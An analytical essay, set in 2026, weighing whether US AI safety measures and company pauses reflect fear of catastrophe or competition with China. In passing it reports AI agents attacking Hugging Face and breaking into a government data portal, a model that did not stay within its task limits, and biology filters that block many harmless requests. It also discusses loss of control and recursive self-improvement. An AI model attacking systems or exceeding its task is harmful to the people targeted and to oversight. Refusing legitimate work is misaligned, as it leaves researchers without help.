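Pauses like these do little to show which motive a company has. A company that feared catastrophe would pause after its agents had attacked someone, but so would one that feared lawsuits, regulators and angry customers. The length of a pause might be better evidence than the decision to start one. For example, if OpenAI had kept withholding its models long after the public and Congress had lost interest, it would be harder to attribute the pause to bad publicity.

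The shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is somewhat better evidence. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had called off the model's planned October release because internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. OpenAI gave up a flagship release while its competitor Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, by Freedom Bunker's count. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold the model, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product and, after the summer's attacks, would have been a legal risk.

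### What Anthropic chose to hold back

Anthropic's best evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, who were to use it to repair their own systems. Mowshowitz reproduces Amodei's October reply to criticism from Calvin. In it, Amodei said that Anthropic had had models of this class since February and made them generally available only in June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. He thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

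Restricting Mythos cost Anthropic sales while competitors were close behind, and no known attack by the model had forced the company to do it. The restriction also fit the danger Anthropic had named and gave other companies time to secure their software.

Amodei's estimate of the sacrifice may still be too high. Anthropic would have spent part of the four months on ordinary testing anyway, and announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises its abilities to future customers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, despite the restriction.

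Anthropic's filters against biological weapons may be a more persistent cost. Because they are set to catch nearly every dangerous request, they also block many harmless ones from biologists. Amodei wrote that scientists joke about this and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. He called it "very painful" because Anthropic wants biomedical researchers as customers. Outsiders could check this claim more easily than most of the others by sending the same legitimate biology questions to several companies' models.

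On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's safety and security. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. He said the company had meanwhile moved people into security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

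The table compares the delay with Amodei's estimate of the American lead. It also includes the waiting periods from his November essay, which apply to using new models in research. We count "a few months" as three.

| Length of delay | Share of a 3-month lead over a US competitor | Share of a 6-month lead over China | Share of a 12-month lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 8% | 4% |
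| Six weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| 60 days | 66% | 33% | 16% |
| 90 days | 99% | 49% | 25% |

These percentages would be right only if all progress stopped during the delay, and Anthropic's did not. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, though only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2. It also had three unreleased models, of which one finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". Anthropic said only later in November that it had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could detect misuse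 better.

Anthropic had also been speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's internal data from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the earlier pace, a year of work produces two years of progress. A six-week halt during that year would lose about twelve weeks of this progress, leaving the company about forty weeks ahead of where the earlier pace would have put it.

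Tech Trenches, a software developer's newsletter, points out that outsiders can't confirm the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. One critic on X suggested that the company had missed its schedule and called this restraint. But in October, Anthropic had told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had delayed pretraining a model by more than a month. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. The prospectus gave the reason as protecting the model's weights from theft, which a firm would also want to do to guard its property.

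### The November essay

Amodei used the delay as an example of what he wanted the law to require of everyone. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared AI models to airliners and asked for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government power to block unsafe releases. The November essay goes further, since the dangers he describes can begin inside the company before any release. He gives five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams summarises:

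- Developers would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

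The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei doesn't think today's models can do this, but he thinks models may be able to soon. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would give people time to study each new model before it helped build the next one.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers can't use the model in work meant to make future models more capable, though they can use it for safety research. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period, which is now about a sixth to a quarter of what he wants Congress to impose.

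The difference matters because Anthropic finishes models quickly. Its three unreleased models were perhaps six or seven weeks apart. At that pace, a company that waited 60 to 90 days would often finish its next model before it could use the previous one for research, so it would have to change how it works. With a 14-day wait, it could use each new model for most of the time until the next one arrived. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and that the essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14-day wait.

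The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and because it would be an American law, it would not bind Chinese laboratories. Like the state laws, it therefore does not fit the containment reading well, although Amodei also wants chip controls to protect the American lead. The law might still benefit Anthropic at home, because if OpenAI and Google had to wait too, Anthropic could be cautious without falling behind them.

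Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, sees something close to Stigler's regulatory capture in this. He told his followers that rules for labs with large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. But Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law, and states to be free to pass stricter rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Critics say Anthropic partly did so in a draft bill that leaked in October.

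Others object that the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do in future. They say companies would therefore continue as before, with a "stamp of approval". These objections are more about whether the plan is adequate than whether Amodei is sincere.

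### How much can the evaluators see?

Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and by October it had largely done so for one organisation, METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff members had company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic feared leaks of the architecture, because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but would try to share details of it when there was a strong reason to.

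METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can make METR remove information in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Shortly before these terms came out, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could say.

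Like Anthropic, OpenAI promised full employee-like access. Mowshowitz thinks neither has given it, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. If Anthropic won't show its architecture to a friendly nonprofit in California, it is very unlikely to show it to Chinese inspectors, so the problem would also affect any future treaty.

Anthropic redacted METR's November report on the pace of development, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the report was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. He admitted that "we redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and explained that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.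 A company would keep such information secret whether it feared runaway AI or wanted to protect its business.

Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), doubts that evaluators of this kind can be independent. He rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside large banks, because those supervisors are there by law and the government can fine the banks. He expects badly paid evaluators to end up applying for jobs at the company they evaluate, and well-paid ones to depend on the company's own investors. He thinks the arrangement resembles Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

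METR avoids part of this problem. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies let it use their models for free. Its staff may still hope for better-paid jobs. But METR has been willing to embarrass Anthropic. In May METR (2026) wrote that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it found that the public version of another had understated how much development was accelerating. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR can make such criticisms public, but it can't make Anthropic slow down.

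### Are the companies sincere?

Mowshowitz lists nine complaints that Calvin had about Anthropic. Some concern its growth: $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team that designs its own chips, and heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research. Others concern its promises and politics, including its weaker safety policy and a letter to Congress in which the company blamed hacking by its models on a misconfiguration. Calvin also objected to the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

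Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the draft bill better. He called the spending ordinary business that predated his September essay, and said the company had changed its safety policy because it needed flexibility. He answered Calvin's list with his own list of costly decisions, including the Mythos delay, the biology filters and Anthropic's support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. Some of his other examples, such as his support for chip controls and the company's refusal to serve Chinese-owned customers, are weaker evidence of fear because they also help America stay ahead.

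He also defended the wish to lead. He describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and competitors copy it. When new recruits have joined because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is ahead, but in November he wrote that it still works to some extent from behind, which weakens the remark about second place. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is also encouraging others to race towards superintelligence, for the sake of safety standards he considers inadequate.

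Critics had another reason for suspicion because Anthropic went public on November 19, raising $81.3 billion, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches observes that the company has repeatedly issued warnings close to product launches or fundraising, though it admits it can't show that anyone planned this. Frontier companies launch products and raise money so often that many warnings would fall near a launch or fundraising round by chance. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, but an index provider was adding the stock that same day, and investors had known about the delay since October. The rise is therefore weak evidence of whether investors thought the delay would be expensive.

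Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to postpone the listing. Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist, also thinks the fear is real. After David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, Albergotti wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it".

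Karpf's view fits the conduct best. Anthropic has delayed models at some cost, but it has not given up its place at the frontier, and Amodei's theory gives him a reason never to do so. In most of these decisions, his fear of catastrophe competes with the race against other American companies. None of the critics here accuses Anthropic of delaying its models to hold China back, and such delays would be unlikely to have that effect.

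Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, proposes a test that doesn't require waiting for Anthropic to fall behind. He says somebody should write the strong federal bill that the November essay describes and see whether the company supports it, and he predicts that it won't.

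## What does the US federal government's own conduct show?

Since January 2025 the federal government has worked harder to stop AI rules than to write them. President Trump and his officials say openly that they want American companies to stay ahead of China, so Chinese critics are right about the rivalry. But these officials usually treat safety rules as an obstacle, and an administration that dismisses safety can't use it much as a pretext, at least at home. The main exception came in June 2026, when officials used export-control powers against two of Anthropic's models.

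### Attempts to override the states

State laws on frontier AI mostly burden American companies, so overriding them with federal law, known as preemption, would lift a domestic restraint. Republicans in Congress first tried preemption by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

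Trump then tried to curb state AI laws himself through Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. He gave his goal as America's "global AI dominance". He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

A president can't repeal a state law by order, though, so the task force has to persuade a judge. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected within days that a president lacks this power, and his group has contested every later move, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

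| Attempt | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Lawsuits, and the loss of some broadband money | State laws stand unless a court rules against them |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not law |
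| Federal Trade Commission policy statement (July 2026) | Would treat state laws as displaced where they conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Would bar new state duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Under revision, so that stricter state laws would survive |

Much of this campaign has little to do with catastrophic risk. Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination by algorithms in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and Colorado replaced it with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

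In Utah, however, the White House opposed a frontier safety bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed duties much like California's for developers above the same threshold of 10^26 operations. A state House committee approved his bill without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary, 69.5% to 30.5%, and plans to reintroduce the bill.

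The best-documented Chinese models fall far below that threshold, so Fiefia's bill would have burdened almost only American companies. If White House officials had wanted to look worried about catastrophe, they could have let it pass and given up little. They may have opposed it because they wanted a single federal law instead, so their opposition doesn't prove that they saw no danger. But in March they asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" standard.

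Technology companies had their own reasons to support preemption. They could want one set of rules for all fifty states whether or not they were concerned about China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions.

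Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, is relevant to the same argument because critics thought it would provide some protection from liability and from stricter state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is now the most important federal proposal. In June they circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing such an override. On November 19 Trahan instead proposed a federal "floor", which would displace only weaker state laws.

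*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. This requirement is a domestic restraint aimed at the danger Amodei put first. The Act has the same threshold as the state laws.

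Trahan's chances improved in November, when Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. But it usually takes 60 senators to end debate on a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each house. She will need some Republican votes, and many more if Trump vetoes the bill.

The federal government is divided on AI policy, which Chinese critics miss when they speak of "Washington" as a single actor. While the White House was fighting state AI laws, two Democrats and a Republican founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which more than two dozen members have joined. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

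### "Whoever wins AI wins"

In September 2026, Trump, Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson all rejected a slowdown after Amodei asked for one. Trump's reason was that "whoever wins AI wins". On September 26, a day after the White House announced its AI dialogue with China, he said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

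He sounded more cautious in November. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, a Czech report on his meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, quotes him as saying that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" were a good thing. When a journalist asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch, but also quotes him declaring that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

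That last phrase counts against the containment reading, because a president who hoped to constrain China with global safety rules would be unlikely to announce that he opposed global rules.

Bessent's argument is closer to what the Chinese critics describe. On November 20 he told CNBC that the best protection against foreign AI was for American laboratories to keep their "substantial lead", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He called the laboratories "our shield" and wanted to preserve their lead through innovation, "access to the best chips" and "smart policy", saying there was "no turning back". His concern was cyberattacks, and he said attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models.

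Here a danger from AI is used as a reason to stay ahead of China. The danger may be real, since a company with better models can probably find and fix software flaws sooner. But that lead would protect Americans only from foreign AI. It would do nothing about the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because those belonged to OpenAI, an American company.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, three days after his remark about brakes, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to deal with AI risks. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

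The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that dismissed its auditor would risk bad publicity and the president's anger. The risk of angering him may be serious for companies that need federal contracts and chip licences, but it depends more on his mood than on the accord's text.

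The accord binds only American companies, so it does not restrict China. It is also weak evidence that the White House fears a catastrophe, because the companies gave up little. The largest of them already published safety frameworks, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Officials who oppose stricter laws could cite the accord as proof that the industry is already acting. If the White House later asked Congress to make the terms compulsory, that would be better evidence that it thinks the audits are necessary.

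### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the administration took a much more drastic step, using export-control powers against two models from an American company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both models went offline for about 18 days.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American export-control statute, lets the Commerce Department restrict transfers of goods, software and technology to foreigners for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California can count as exporting it to that person's country, so the department can disrupt an American company's work at home even when nothing leaves the United States. But the Act is not a product safety law, and it has no procedure for deciding whether a model is safe for Americans to use.

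Officials who use this power are most likely worried about foreign access. They may fear that hackers abroad will use a model to attack American networks, or that a rival will distil it or steal its weights. Keeping foreigners away from a model does much less to prevent loss of control, because the model can escape its makers just as easily when all its users are American.

The use of export controls doesn't settle the question, however, because the administration had few other powers. Congress had passed no law that lets officials take a dangerous frontier model off the market, which is why Amodei was asking for one that same month. An official who feared that a model would misbehave might have used export controls simply because they were available. It would be more informative to know whether Anthropic had to fix a fault in the models' behaviour to get them back, which would point to safety,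 or screen out foreign users, which would point to access.

Officials may also have been motivated by a quarrel with Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in March, so they may have been more willing to act against it than against its competitors. If OpenAI or Google had models with similar abilities in June and officials left them alone, the suspension would be harder to attribute to the technology.

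None of these explanations has much to do with containing China. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies, so the suspension could take little more from Chinese users, while American customers lost the models too. The eighteen-day suspension could have shortened a six-month lead over China by at most about a tenth, since research on the next models could continue. Still, a government interested only in beating China would not normally interrupt the sales of one of its best laboratories.

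Customers in other countries may have drawn a different conclusion, that the American government can cut off a service they depend on. Whatever the reason for the suspension, it gives Chinese officials a strong example to use when they tell developing countries not to rely on American technology.

### The dialogue with China

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington on September 24, and their governments announced that the dialogue would continue. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

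Such a channel could help prevent the mistake Xiao warned of, in which one government takes the other's malfunction for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure on their own. The possibility is not remote, since OpenAI's agents had already broken into an Australian government data portal. But the investor Stephen Wu pointed out that a hotline's value depends on how the text defines an "incident" and on who answers at each end. A stolen model, an intrusion and a market crash would need different experts.

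*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on November 10 Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". No general federal law requires American companies to do such testing, so Bessent was offering to discuss with China a precaution that his own government had left largely to the companies and the states.

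The next exchange was due "by November 2026" according to the American announcement and "in November" according to the Chinese one, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) has "safety risks" where Xinhua's report of Xi's remarks had "security risks". Accounts of the trip describe no separate session at which officials compared testing methods or settled how the incident channel would work, so whether the exchange took place depends on whether the leaders' discussion counts as one. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the summit ended without a major breakthrough.

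Its most specific result was an understanding about weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI must not take major military actions on its own. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that understanding. The new one is broader, but its exact scope is unknown.

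The dialogue weakly passes the test of reciprocity. Each country gets the same warnings and takes part in the same discussions, so the United States is not demanding anything it refuses to do itself. But neither country has accepted a limit on its AI development or let the other's inspectors in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump felt freer to allow the talks because he was confident of the American lead. In that case, the talks may end if a Chinese model catches up with the best American ones.

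The same American officials are running the talks and the restrictions. Bessent set up the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department published a rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies through overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury, Bessent's department, wrote that rule with the National Security Council. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that the United States will share warnings about AI but not the means to build it.

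China's government also prefers a different forum, the UN. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that when the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough for global AI governance, he said China wanted to uphold the UN as the "main channel". China can look for allies there among countries that have no frontier laboratories, so its preference may reflect a concern for fairness, an interest in discourse power, or both.

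### Rivalry without a safety pretext

If American officials wanted to use AI safety to hold China back, we would expect them to sign international declarations about catastrophic risk and press other governments to adopt American tests. They would probably also keep some mild rules at home, because other countries are unlikely to accept limits that the United States has rejected for itself.

The Trump administration has mostly done the reverse. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The United States then declined to sign the summit's joint statement, which China signed. Open rivalry explains this conduct better, and an open rival does not need a pretext. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top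 policy official, said on December 1, 2026, that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" but did "insist on a favorable balance of power" in the region.

The administration does admit to the rule-setting motive. The White House predicted in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". The plan recommends exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and it objects that many of those bodies favour burdensome regulation. Chinese officials who suspect that Americans want to write the world's AI rules therefore have good evidence. But this administration wants light rules, and it expects to spread them by selling American technology.

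A defender of the containment reading might reply that officials can ignore safety at home and still invoke it against China, as Bessent did with his shield. This version of the reading is better but narrower, because it applies only to particular measures against China and not to American safety policy in general.

The original version fits the Biden administration better, because its officials promoted AI safety worldwide through the AI Safety Institute while restricting China's access to chips. But Biden's 2023 executive order also required American developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. His officials also discussed AI risks with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

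Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on his first day back in office, perhaps because it was Biden's or because companies disliked it. But he kept restrictions on chip exports, which suggests that he saw them as useful against China and saw the safety rules as a burden on Americans.

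## Which measures restrain only China, and does catastrophic risk explain them?

The US government restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent, warns American developers about Chinese distillation of their models, and publishes reports on the faults of Chinese models. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned customers. None of these measures limits what an American lab may build. Officials have usually justified the chip rules by pointing to China's military, which explains the rules better than fear of catastrophe does. Measures that make it harder to steal a dangerous model, or to copy its abilities, more plausibly reduce misuse.

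"Rival-only" is a slightly loose label for the chip rules, because they also cover Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes. But China is the only one of these countries with developers near the frontier.

| Measure | Main reason given | What it does | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls (October 2022, extended 2023) | China's military modernisation | Require licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools | In force |
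| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks; smuggling of chips | Required licences worldwide for chips and for the weights of the largest closed models | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| H200 licences (January 2026) | Strength of the American technology industry | Allow sales of an older chip, with a 25% duty | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Evasion of the chip controls | Requires licences for data centres that rent large clusters to Chinese companies | In force |
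| Distillation advisory (September 2026) | Extraction of American companies' capabilities | Recommends defences to American developers | Advice only |
| Anthropic's ownership rule (September 2025) | Military and intelligence use; distillation | Refuses companies with majority Chinese ownership | In force |
| AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH bills | China's access to advanced chips | Would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Attached to the defence bill, not yet law |

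### What officials said the chip controls were for

When the Commerce Department issued its first broad controls on October 7, 2022, it said China used advanced computing to build military systems (including weapons of mass destruction), speed up military decisions, and abuse human rights. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* also gives military modernisation as the target. The department's announcement did not mention loss of control over AI or terrorists who might use it to design a virus.

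Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the strategy in a speech. He said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies, and that in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

That is a statement about advantage. An official trying to prevent a particular danger could say how much computing power was too much to sell, but seeking a larger lead sets no such limit. Qian recalls in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Some made Amodei's argument that a larger lead would let American companies slow down, but that argument can justify any restriction unless someone specifies how large the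 lead must be.

The first controls covered chips that were both fast at calculating and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip with slower connections that it could legally sell to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 the department replaced the connection speed criterion with "performance density", which relates a chip's calculating speed to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to keep buyers from shipping chips to China through them.

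The controls are a plausible but blunt way to hold back China's military. The army can use models that civilian companies train, and American officials can't easily tell who uses a chip after its sale. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a modest number of smuggled chips might meet many military needs. The controls may also protect against catastrophe by reducing the number of Chinese laboratories that can train a dangerous model. However, they don't take into account how carefully a buyer tests its models, and they treat a cluster for cancer research the same as one for a frontier laboratory.

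The Biden administration came much closer to citing catastrophic risk in January 2025, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule and warned that powerful AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with conditions that varied by destination (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). Eighteen close allies faced few limits, while most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, faced caps.

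The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and set security standards for storing them. These requirements fit the stated danger well because they make theft harder. The caps on chip exports to Poland and Switzerland are harder to explain that way. Officials worried that companies would divert chips from such countries to China, but they also wanted to keep the industry at home. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for the research organisation RAND, told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the administration was asking "how we keep that leadership here".

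In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It thus gave up the measure whose drafters had said the most about catastrophic misuse but kept the older controls, which earlier officials had justified by citing China's military.

### Renting chips abroad

The rental loophole that Amodei wanted Washington to close came from the wording of the 2023 rules. They banned exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether this covered a Malaysian data centre selling computing time to a Chinese customer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of advanced American chips.

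The rule of November 2026 requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". One chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

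DeepSeek trained V3 on chips with raw speed similar to the H200's, so 760 H200s could repeat its main training run in roughly five months. At the same efficiency, they would need about twelve years to reach 10^26 operations, where the American state laws begin to apply. The federal government therefore restricts Chinese companies at far less computing power than the states chose as their threshold for catastrophic risk. Such a low limit is more what we would expect from officials who want to slow Chinese AI in general, though it could also make sense to someone who thinks smaller models are dangerous.

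Data centres need no licence for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests videos or products to users, although they must report that they are using this exemption. An administration that simply wanted to damage Chinese technology companies would have little reason to exempt one of their most profitable uses of AI, except perhaps to protect the data centres' income.

The department also had to change its interpretation of the law. It had long advised that selling computing time was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department appears to claim that power in the new rule without the bill. The department now says that its 2023 rules already banned the practice, though companies have built data centres for it.

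### Selling chips under licence

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to comply with earlier rules. The administration said it worried that buyers would put H20s in a supercomputer. Three months later officials changed course. Bessent described the H20 as a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The agreement was legally awkward because the Constitution bans taxes on exports and the main export-control statute bars fees for licence applications.

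Trump went further in December 2025 and agreed to sales of the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The US government's share rose to 25%. The H200s had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that officials could collect the money as an import duty. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the Chinese government worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

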